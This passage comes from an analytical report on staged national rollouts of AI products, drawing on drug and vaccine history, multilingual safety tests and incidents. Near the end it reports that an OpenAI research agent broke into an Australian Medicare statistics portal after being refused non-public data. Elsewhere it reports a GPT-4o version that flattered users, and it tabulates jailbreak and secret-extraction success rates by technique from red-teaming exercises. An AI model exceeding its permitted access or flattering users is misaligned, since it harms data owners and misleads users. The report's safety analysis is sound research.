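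| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic vaccine | 76% | 2 | 4 |

AI users may report even less than doctors do. A doctor knows that side effects exist and where to report them, while someone who followed bad advice from a chatbot may blame herself. (A law that obliged companies to report incidents would help only with those the companies had heard about.)

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can often read the conversation in which something went wrong. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations in multiple languages. The judges found problems that users described or hinted at, and some that users apparently hadn't noticed. This kind of review could greatly raise the reporting fraction for harms that are visible in the text, but it will help less when an answer gives a wrong dose and looks ordinary until the patient takes it.

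Human reviewers also have to act on what the software flags, and they are scarce. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

A test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents suggests another weakness. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

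Two in 450 is not a reporting fraction, because not every prompt called for an alert and OpenAI may record more than it tells parents. But if the alerts depend on an account's history, they work worst for new users. Every user is new in a product's first weeks, which is when the first market is supposed to reveal the product's faults.

### Harms that take months

A person who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot may never have an incident that she could put a date to.

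Suppose the fault in the three-pattern example causes harm that becomes visible only after 26 weeks. Everything else stays the same.

| Pattern | Weeks to the fix | Expected incidents by the fix, including those not yet visible |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 45 | 90 |
| Wave | 33 | 330 |
| Sprinkler | 31 | 1,230 |

The 26 weeks act like a longer response lag, because the product keeps doing harm while nobody knows. A sprinkler launch now finds the fault only 14 weeks sooner than a waterfall and harms almost 14 times as many people. Slow harms are therefore the best argument for starting in one country, as long as the developer is willing to stay there for most of a year.

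Short studies don't replace such a long stage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But a month is short for studying a dependence that builds up over a year. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, fewer than one in 981 users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Heavy use may also be a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

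### When the model changes during the stage

A developer can update a hosted model at any time, and every update makes the earlier evidence less useful. In its October 2025 figures, OpenAI compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 with an improved version, dated 3 October in one chart. The two versions are seven weeks apart, so a 15-week stage could easily include two or three versions of a model.

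OpenAI estimated that this update and other new safeguards had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Suppose an update reduces the fault in the three-pattern example by the same proportion after seven weeks in one country. Fewer people are harmed each week, but the developer needs about 30 weeks in total, instead of 15, for a 95 per cent chance of receiving a report. If it receives none, it may conclude that the fault never existed.

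The opposite case is worse, because if an update in week 14 introduces a new fault, the earlier quiet weeks provide no evidence about it. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model unchanged for the whole stage, but it would then have to hold back improvements that might protect people. A reasonable compromise is to repair serious faults immediately, save other changes for the next stage and restart the count of user-weeks after any update that substantially changes the model's behaviour.

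Some faults survive an update, and evidence of them from the old version still applies to the new one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users absurdly and restored the March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version had the same fault.

### Finding a baseline

Even a developer that recorded every incident would have to work out which ones its product had caused. If 3,000 users a week in the first market show signs of suicidal planning, the developer needs to know how many would have been in the same state without the product. Comparing the country before and after the launch may not answer this, because other things change as well. A September launch, for example, coincides with the start of the school year, and a January launch follows the holidays.

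The Youth AI Safety Institute had a baseline for ChatGPT's behaviour, but not for its effect on teenagers. It tested ChatGPT shortly before the teen mode launched in August 2026 and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Some protections got worse. Because there was no comparison group of accounts that stayed unchanged, the cause may have been the teen mode or some other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT in those weeks.

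Companies routinely test a new version by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The comparison favoured release because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off. OpenAI released it to everybody on a Friday and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The comparison had missed the problem because OpenAI measured whether people liked the product, not whether it was good for them.

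Medical researchers can get a comparison group from a staged release by running a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) defines this as a trial in which participants or groups receive a treatment one after another, in random order, until all have it. Those still waiting serve as the comparison. Waterfall or wave entry becomes a stepped-wedge trial if the developer chooses the order of countries at random.

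The table shows an invented example with three regions. The figures are emergency visits for mental health crises per 100,000 people, and an asterisk means the region has the product.

| Region | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 112* | 111* | 119* |
| Centre | 100 | 108 | 108* | 117* |
| South | 100 | 108 | 104 | 114* |

Visits in the North rise by 12 after the launch, but they also rise by 8 in the two regions without the product, so only 4 of the 12 are likely due to it. In months 7 to 9, visits in the North are 7 above those in the South, while the Centre, which has only just received the product, is 4 above. The harm seems to grow with time. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* lists the ability to study such changes as one of the design's advantages, which makes the design well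 suited to studying harms that develop slowly. In the last three months every region has the product, so the developer can compare only longer use with shorter use.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between regions in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between periods in the same region. Only vertical comparisons make full use of the random order in which regions receive the treatment. The paper also warns that it is unethical to delay a treatment just to measure its effect if there is no real doubt that it works. If a phased introduction is inevitable, the design is legitimate and gives better evidence than most evaluations without randomisation. A developer that has already decided to release in stages for safety is in that position, so drawing lots to set the order adds few drawbacks.

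Randomising the release order conflicts with choosing the first market for its good reporting or representative users. The developer could first select a group of suitable countries and then randomise the order within it. With so few countries, those that start early may still differ by chance in important ways from those that wait.

The comparison is less reliable for AI products than in medicine because people in the waiting regions may get around the border, as many Chinese scientists did with ChatGPT, or use a rival's chatbot. If they use a rival's, the trial measures how much better or worse this product is than the alternatives. For a developer deciding whether to expand, that is more useful than knowing the effect of chatbots in general, but a government that wants to know whether chatbots cause psychosis would learn little from it.

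A stepped-wedge trial also can't find rare harms. If a region normally has 10,000 emergency visits in three months, chance alone will often move the total by 100 and sometimes by 200. The 30 incidents that occur before detection in the three-pattern example would be too few to distinguish from that variation. To find such harms, the developer still depends on somebody recognising an individual case and reporting it.

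## Whether findings from one country hold in the next

When a developer finds a harmful fault in the first market, later countries benefit only if they would have had the same fault and the repair works there too. The longest experience with this comes from medicine, where countries have shared evidence of harm for more than sixty years and researchers have measured how much it helps. But the reasons this evidence transfers easily in medicine apply only partly to AI.

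### What patients abroad have revealed

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also recommended to pregnant women for nausea. The company Grünenthal began selling it without a prescription in West Germany in 1957, and it became one of the country's most popular sleeping pills. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. As Henninger explains in *Drug Lag*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had only sixty days to reject a new drug before the company could market it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. One of her concerns was nerve damage in long-term users, which she had read about in a letter in a British medical journal.

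In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that thalidomide was causing babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month. The American company dropped its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed several thousand babies in Europe but a small number in the United States, where most of the cases came from trial samples the company had given to doctors.

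Nobody planned thalidomide's release to be staged. The drug sold heavily in West Germany for four years before Lenz publicly linked it to birth defects. The United States escaped only because Kelsey's questions about other matters had by then delayed approval for fourteen months. If the drug had entered countries on a fixed timetable, a few months apart, it would have reached American pharmacies long before Lenz's warning.

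Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, looked for the same effect in drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, many of which had been sold abroad first. Olson counted the adverse reactions reported in the first two years after American approval and used regression to adjust for differences such as a drug's novelty and its patients' age and sex. Drugs that had been used abroad for longer had fewer reported reactions in the United States.

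Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, even though there was no foreign record to learn from. If her regression is the usual kind for counts, the difference is about 40 per cent. She suggests that companies may have launched a drug in the United States first when they had an especially strong application. If companies choose the order of countries partly by how safe they expect a product to be, a simple comparison of first and later countries can misstate how much the later ones learned.

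An earlier study by Grabowski and Wang, *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used 293 new drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 to estimate the size of the benefit. A drug that reached the United States 12 months after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than one launched there first, compared with an average of 60. Reports fell as the delay grew longer, but an earlier foreign launch made no significant difference by itself. Longer FDA reviews didn't clearly reduce serious reactions, so a year of use by foreign patients seems to have revealed more about a drug's risks than another year of review. Olson points out that Grabowski and Wang didn't test the order of launch and the length of the delay together, so the figure of 20 is only a rough guide.

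Both studies rely on voluntary reports, and doctors may report fewer reactions to a drug whose side effects are already well known abroad, which would exaggerate the benefit of waiting. On the other hand, both studies include only drugs that the FDA approved. They therefore miss drugs like thalidomide, which was kept off the US market because of foreign experience, even though waiting helped most in that case.

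Evidence about new drugs now mostly passes from the United States to other countries. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, reports that over half of new drugs launch first in the United States, on average about a year before they reach another country.

### The malaria vaccine pilot

The World Health Organization (WHO) deliberately staged the release of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine. A large trial in Africa had shown that the vaccine worked, but *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* describes three worrying results from the same trial. Among children who were at least five months old when they joined, there were 21 cases of meningitis in the vaccinated groups and one in the control group, although vaccinated children outnumbered the others only two to one. The vaccinated groups also had more cases of cerebral malaria, and vaccinated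 girls died more often than unvaccinated girls. Nobody could explain these results, and the cases and deaths were not concentrated in the days after vaccination.

The WHO therefore recommended a pilot, which began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports its first two years. Health authorities divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each and drew lots to decide which would get the vaccine in 2019 and which would wait, as in a stepped-wedge trial. Researchers trained staff in 18 hospitals to diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria, and sent interviewers to families whose children had died. They had calculated that two years would yield enough cases to detect each problem if it was as large as in the earlier trial.

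The table compares the trial with the pilot. A ratio of 1 means that the vaccine made no difference.

| Worry | In the trial, vaccinated against control | Ratio in the pilot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 21 cases against 1 | 0.63 | 0.22–1.79 |
| Cerebral malaria | 43 cases against 10 | 1.03 | 0.61–1.74 |
| Deaths of girls | 2.4% against 1.3% | 1.03, relative to boys | 0.88–1.21 |

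By April 2021 more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose, and none of the three problems had reappeared. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32 per cent among children old enough to have had three doses, and deaths from causes other than injury fell by 9 per cent. In October 2021 the WHO recommended the vaccine for all areas with moderate or high malaria transmission. The pilot had reduced deaths by 13 per cent after four years, according to *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up*.

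The result is less certain for cerebral malaria than for the other two. About a quarter of one-year-olds in the vaccine areas hadn't received a dose, which would make any harm harder to detect. Asante and colleagues adjusted the effect size they expected to account for this, and could not rule out an effect of that size on cerebral malaria.

Later countries gained from the pilot even though it found no new fault, because it removed a suspicion that might have kept a useful vaccine from them. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so they could equip the right hospitals and work out how many cases they needed. A developer could prepare a first market in the same way, by listing the worrying results from its laboratory tests and deciding how it would recognise each problem among real users. It would still need a way to notice unexpected problems. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01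 malaria vaccine implementation programme* explains that the pilot also strengthened ordinary side-effect reporting to catch rare reactions nobody had predicted.

The WHO also limited its recommendation to areas with moderate or high malaria transmission, like the pilot regions. Those areas may have differed more from the pilot regions in other ways. The organisers had chosen regions with good childhood vaccination services, so countries with weaker services couldn't assume that 62 to 66 per cent of their children would get all three initial doses, as in the pilot. *POST introduction evaluation (PIE) of the malaria vaccine* describes how practical lessons from the three countries helped improve later introductions elsewhere.

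### Why medical evidence carries over

These findings were useful in other countries because people's bodies work in much the same way everywhere, the product stayed the same, and the harm fell on the person treated or, with thalidomide, on her child.

People in different regions can respond differently to the same drug. Since 1998 an international guideline has let drug regulators ask for a "bridging study", a small trial in the new region that checks whether foreign results apply there. If they do, the regulator can rely on the large foreign trial without repeating it.

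The closest equivalent in AI is that people in every country can use the same model. If its training has made it agree with users too readily, Kenyans and Canadians both get a model trained that way. But its behaviour also depends on what people write to it, including in which language, so it can be safer for one group than for another.

An AI product is also less fixed than a vaccine. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi gave the doses at slightly different ages, but they used the same vaccine. A hosted model may go through several versions between its release in the first country and its release in the third, and the developer may add different filters or connect it to different local services in each country.

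The third condition matters because it lets researchers count all the harm in one place. To find out whether RTS,S caused meningitis, they could watch hospitals near the children who might have received it. But if a swindler in the first market uses an AI system to cheat pensioners abroad, police in the first market may never hear of it. The developer could then conclude that the release had caused little harm and expect the same in the next country.

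### The same model in another language

Several groups have tested whether models behave as safely in other languages as they do in English. The simplest comparison, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3 per cent, with rates from 6.7 per cent in Tagalog to 10.7 per cent in Swahili and Bengali.

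By the rule of three, no failures in 75 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate in English of up to 4 per cent. So the gap may be smaller than it looks, though it is probably not zero. Software did both the translation and the marking, which adds some doubt.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. It found no later published exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language results. The language test used human reviewers and covered two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, from French and Japanese to Telugu and Swahili. The requests concerned privacy,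 violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property. A further set consisted of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

On average, reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers safe and relevant, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. English generally did best, but every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. But on jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so a developer can't assume that a competitor's result applies to its own model.

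English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English's acceptance rate was about 8 points below the best language's for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Some answers also seemed safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. French reviewers describe a test in which the model was supposed to refuse to discuss space travel and was asked to decode a message about the Moon landing. It wrongly decoded the message as a question about the world's largest country, and so passed. A later version that understands the language better can comply with harmful requests that the old one misunderstood. A developer that improves a model's Swahili should therefore repeat its safety tests in Swahili, even if the old version passed.

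The institutes later tested agents in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that for these tests they used two AI judges instead of one and also translated the models' standing instructions. This change was useful because a product launched in Japan may still run on instructions that its developer wrote in English.

Singapore has organised two regional exercises in which invited experts tried to make AI systems misbehave (red teaming). The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from IMDA, the government agency responsible for digital industries, covers the one in late 2024. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, by asking everyday questions. Reviewers accepted 1,335 of their examples, 69.4 per cent of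 them in regional languages and the rest in English. The testers may have made more attempts in their own languages or been better at finding bias in them, so these percentages don't measure how often the models failed in each language.

The January 2026 exercise did produce rates. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract secret information from simulated apps built on two models, Gemma 3 and the Southeast Asian model SEA-LION. They attempted the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language.

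| Kind of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request behind its wording | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how the system breaks up text | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

The largest gap is for attacks that exploit how the system breaks up text. There is almost no gap for technical tasks, and English did worse for politeness and authority. The testers repeated the challenges, so they may have done better in whichever language came second. They were also native speakers of most of the regional languages, but not necessarily of English.

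Testers' strategies carried over no more reliably from one regional language to another. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within half an hour, then tried the same strategy on systems in other languages, including Malay, with much less success. A developer that has released a system safely in English and Vietnamese therefore still knows rather little about how safe it would be in Malay.

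Most of the models in these tests were small, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. Leading hosted models may have smaller gaps between languages, but the tests don't measure this. The tests also measure answers in artificial situations, not real incidents, so a model that gives twice as many unsafe answers in Swahili may cause more or less than twice as much harm in Kenya.

### Behaviour, use and consequences

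Results can differ between countries because the model behaves differently, because people use it differently, or because laws and services change what happens after a bad answer. The incident rate is roughly the product of three numbers:

incidents per user-week = u × f × c

Here u is the number of risky requests a user makes per week, f is the share of those requests that the model answers badly, and c is the share of bad answers that lead to an incident. The table gives invented figures for a medical assistant in two countries.

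| | First country | Next country |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests per 1,000 user-weeks (u) | 20 | 40 |
| Share handled badly (f) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of bad answers that lead to an incident (c) | 2% | 6% |
| Incidents per million user-weeks | 20 | 240 |

The next country has twelve times as many incidents as the first, but a test that asked the model the same questions in both languages would show only twice as many mistakes in the next country's language. If the developer then retrained the model and halved its mistakes everywhere, the next country would still have 120 incidents per million user-weeks, six times as many as the first country had before the retraining.

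The safety tests across languages mainly measure f, and even those results depend on how formally the testers write. Canada's institute, which contributed the Farsi results to the joint exercise, translated the requests into formal Farsi and warned that people might chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. In Singapore's second exercise, testers extracted secrets more easily with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. A developer that tests only formal language may therefore underestimate f.

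People's needs affect u. Someone who lives far from a clinic may ask an AI medical assistant about a child's fever, while someone in a large city would ask a doctor. The same model then handles more serious questions in the remote area than in the city.

Local services affect c. A wrong antibiotic dose is less dangerous where a pharmacist has to check a doctor's prescription than where people can buy the drug at a market stall. Whether an answer is harmful at all can also depend on local law. The Canadian reviewers found that one request in the joint test, meant to provoke a copyright violation, was invalid in Canada because T.S. Eliot's work had been out of copyright there since 2016. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, his work is protected until the end of 2035.

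Separating these causes helps the developer choose a remedy. If f is high, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter in the local language. If u is high, it may need to direct people to a clinic or restrict a function. If c is high, a better model would help, but so would an agreement with local pharmacists. The developer can measure f before launch, but usually has to learn about u from users in the new country and about c from doctors, lawyers and others who work there.

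### Which findings to expect again

A fault in the software that runs the model should appear in every country. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug was in the code that handled users' data, so it did not depend on their language or local law, and OpenAI's repair protected users everywhere.

A fault from training should usually carry over too, but its strength may vary. A model that learned to flatter users in English will probably flatter them in Portuguese, since both languages use the weights that training changed, though how often it does so and how people respond may differ. Findings about local knowledge and custom carry over least.

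| Finding in the first market | Will it hold in the next country? |
|---|---|
| Users can see each other's data | Yes, if both use the same software |
| The model flatters users or agrees with delusions | Probably, but perhaps more or less often |
| A trick gets past the safeguards | Often, but a repair in English may not stop it in other languages |
| The model misses local insults | No, because the next country has different ones |
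| The model gives wrong instructions for voting | No, because election rules differ |
| The model gives medical advice that conflicts with local practice | Only where practice is the same |

The categories of insult differ between countries. When experts in Singapore's first exercise named their main concerns about bias, those from India added caste to the common list and those from South Korea added physical appearance. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduced a separate test for Singapore, SGToxicGuard, because few researchers had examined how well safety mechanisms work in the region's minority languages. A model that passes an American test for racist language may not have been tested on insults that a Singaporean would recognise.

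If no election takes place during the first stage, the developer learns nothing about how its product behaves during one. Even if one does, the developer still learns little about whether the model describes the next country's voting rules correctly.

Medical practice can differ between countries that share a language. Americans usually measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and Britons in millimoles per litre. For the same blood sugar level, the American number is about 18 times as large. A reading of 7 is an emergency in American units but only slightly high before breakfast in British ones. An assistant that assumes American units could send a healthy British user to hospital or, worse, tell someone whose British reading of 20 is already very high to eat sugar.

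Finding a fault in one country is better evidence about the next country than finding none. When Lenz linked thalidomide to missing limbs in West Germany, regulators in other countries had good reason to keep the drug out. If he had found nothing, it might still have caused other harm in people who took it differently. Finding no faults is even weaker evidence for AI, because a fault that occurs only in Bengali can't appear among people who use only English. A developer should therefore act on a serious finding everywhere, but treat a first stage without faults as reassurance only for countries where people use the product in similar ways.

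### Starting in an English-speaking country

Releasing first in an English-speaking country will reveal software faults and many faults from training, but it will reveal little about harms that depend on another language. Testing the Llama model in English would have shown no problem before it entered countries where it gave unsafe answers to about one in eleven harmful requests.

Starting in a different country wouldn't solve this. A first stage in Japan could miss the privacy failures that were more common in English, and it would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in Swahili. Cultural distance isn't a reliable guide to which language to test next either, because an index of values doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work in a language such as Korean.

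In English-speaking countries, groups who speak other languages are usually too small to reveal rare faults, even where there are many such speakers overall. Vij and colleagues note that Cantonese is among the ten languages most often spoken at home in Canada. Suppose 1 per cent of the 2 million weekly users in a first market write in Cantonese, and a fault in Cantonese is as rare and as seldom reported as the one in the three-pattern example. Those 20,000 users would take about 29 years to reach the 30 million user-weeks that make a report very likely. For a fault a hundred times as common, they would need 15 weeks. Even then, Cantonese speakers in Canada live under Canadian law and use Canadian hospitals, so their experience may not match that of people in Hong Kong.

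The developer's monitoring may also work less well in later markets. In the joint exercise, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. A developer that relies on such a judge to read conversations could record fewer incidents in Japan than in Canada just because the judge missed more of them there.

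The developer can reduce these problems with its own bridging study. Before each launch in a new language, local testers would test the model's behaviour and recheck every fix from earlier stages, and local reviewers would check a sample of the AI judge's decisions. The first country in each major language would get a longer stage and closer monitoring than later countries with the same language. In wave entry, the developer could put one country from each language group in the first wave and admit only a small number of users in each.

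A test like this takes little time if failures are common. At the 9.3 per cent failure rate in the Llama test, about 31 independent requests would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one unsafe answer. In Singapore's second exercise, teams of about five people had three hours to test in both English and the regional language, and every tester extracted at least one secret in each.

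## Harm that crosses borders

Unlike the malaria vaccine, which could harm only the children who received it, an AI product can harm people who have never used it, including people in countries its developer hasn't entered yet. This causes two problems for release by country. First, harm may occur in another country, which changes who suffers, who notices and who has a say. Second, harm may not grow with the number of countries served, because one user or one agent is enough to cause it.

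A country-by-country release can limit harm that crosses borders and fail to limit harm that doesn't. Suppose a developer has launched an image tool only in Canada, and a man in Toronto uses it to make a fake nude picture of a singer in Seoul. The harm has crossed a border, but keeping the tool out of nineteen other countries still prevents the pictures people there would have made. Now suppose a gang in Montreal uses an AI agent released only in Canada to shut down the Toronto stock exchange. The harm has stayed in Canada, but keeping the agent out of the other countries did nothing to prevent the attack.

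### What staging can avert

A simple formula shows how differently the two problems affect a staged release. It is illustrative, and so are all the numbers in it:

harm averted = p · d · [(N − 1)h + (1 − q)K]

Here p is the chance that the product has a hidden defect, d is the chance of detecting it in the first market, and N is the number of countries. h is the harm that use in each country would cause, wherever the victims live. K is the harm that a single misuse can cause, and q is the chance that this misuse happens in the first stage. If the developer finds the defect in time, it averts the harm from use in the other N − 1 countries, plus K if the misuse hasn't happened yet.

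Without staging, the expected harm is p(Nh + K). With 20 countries, a 10 per cent chance of a defect, h = 1 and K = 0, the expected harm is 2. If d is 0.6, staging averts 0.1 × 0.6 × 19 = 1.14, or 57 per cent of that harm.

| Situation | d | h | K | q | Share of expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with each country and the developer hears of it | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | – | 57% |
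| The same, but incidents land abroad unseen | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | – | 28.5% |
| One misuse does all the harm | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | 0.9 | 6% |

Better monitoring helps in the first two situations but hardly at all in the third, where one misuse does all the damage. If the developer were certain to detect the defect, staging would avert 95 per cent of the harm in either of the first two situations but only 10 per cent in the third.

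These percentages overstate the benefit of staging because the formula assumes that the developer finds the defect before the second country opens, that the repair works everywhere, and that under a simultaneous launch nobody would find the defect in time to prevent any harm. A simultaneous launch can reveal a fault much sooner, as in the three-pattern example.

Losing reports from abroad is also less serious for common harms than the drop from 57 to 28.5 per cent suggests. If the developer can expect m reports of a defect during the first stage, and one is enough, then

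d = 1 − e^(−m)

A d of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.9 expected reports, and d falls to 0.3 if about 60 per cent of expected reports are lost. If the developer could expect ten reports, the same loss would leave about four, still enough for a 98 per cent chance of finding the defect. Harm that occurs abroad therefore mainly hinders the detection of defects that were already hard to detect.

In the third situation, the share of harm that staging averts depends almost entirely on q. If the one dangerous user were equally likely to live in any of the twenty countries and couldn't get past the border, q would be 0.05 and staging would again avert 57 per cent of the harm. But determined attackers will try to get access before the release reaches their country. As the example of the ten criminal groups showed, even if the border stops most of them, at least one will probably get through.

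Even the 6 per cent depends on the developer finding the defect by some means other than the attack. If the attack is the first sign of the defect, staging averts none of K, though it may still prevent a second attack.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users flooded Grok's public account on X with requests to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

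Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days. They classified 525,000 of the images with AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a random sample of 20,000 images and a broader definition, and estimated that just over three million were sexualized images of men, women or children.

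The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given chance variation in a sample of that size, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, so 23,000 is not a minimum, as "at least" implies in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

These estimates don't show where the victims lived. But the users only needed a photo, so they could have been on a different continent from the person in it.

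Staging could still have prevented most of the harm. Suppose X had first offered the image tool in a country with 5 per cent of its users, and those users had used it as much as users elsewhere did. Grok would have publicly posted about 90,000 sexualized images of women for them in nine days, or 10,000 a day. X could have recognised the problem on the first day. If it had then stopped the rollout, the other 95 per cent of the images would never have existed, wherever the women in them lived.

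That assumes the first stage would have included the surge. In the nine days before Musk's post, the account had made only 311,762 images. The total then rose fourteenfold, although X entered no new countries. A first stage that ended at Christmas would have led X to expect much milder use of the tool.

It also assumes that X wanted to find out about Grok's defects. Vergnolle argues that the company chose to leave Grok without safeguards, either by removing them or by never building them. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that the company's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A first market can reveal a hidden defect, but it adds little when the developer already knows about the defect and accepts it.

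### What national blocks could do

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed within a day, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) reports that the Philippines announced a block on 15 January. On 14 January, X had said it would use geofencing to stop people from making images of others in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever this was illegal.

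All these measures depend on the user's location, not the victim's. In the Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026), Rachel Morrogh, the head of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said that users in other countries could presumably still alter images of people in countries where it was illegal. A block in Indonesia can stop a man in Jakarta from digitally undressing his neighbour in a photo, but not a man in Texas who has the same photo. X could hardly base the rule on the victim's country, because a photo doesn't usually show where the person in it lives. To protect the neighbour, X has to apply the safeguard to every user.

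X did announce one such safeguard, which stopped the Grok account from putting real people into revealing clothes for any user. But it covered only that account. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the next day people could still edit images for free through a button on X and through Grok's website and app. A free account based in California still produced images of people in bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues noted that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

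Moving the images out of public view makes them harder to detect. A woman who sees a sexualized picture of herself on X can complain at once, as some did. If a stranger abroad makes the picture in a private app, she may never find out, or only when somebody sends it to her. The same model fault could therefore belong in the first row of the table when the images are public and in the second when they are private.

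The blocks were short. Malaysia lifted its restrictions in late January, after confirming that the company had added safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia followed on 1 February, ending a three-week block. Indonesia's government promised to keep checking for violations and to reimpose the ban if it found any, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive.

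Threatening to block the product gave these governments some influence over the company. How much is unclear, because Britain, the European Union and California were putting pressure on it at the same time. In a staged release, the government of a country that is still waiting for the product can't make that threat, even though its citizens can appear in the pictures from the first day of the release.

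A regulator can also investigate a company for harm to its citizens, but an investigation may take far longer than a stage of a release. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026, eleven months after the surge.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in during the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The Australian government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026,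 *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. But the agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, so the breach didn't depend on any Australian having access to the agent.

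OpenAI found the breach almost eight weeks later, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and Services Australia learned of it only when OpenAI wrote in September. If the United States had been the first market and a customer there had been running the agent, the American record would have shown no incident, because a user who asks for figures on medical spending and gets them has no reason to complain.

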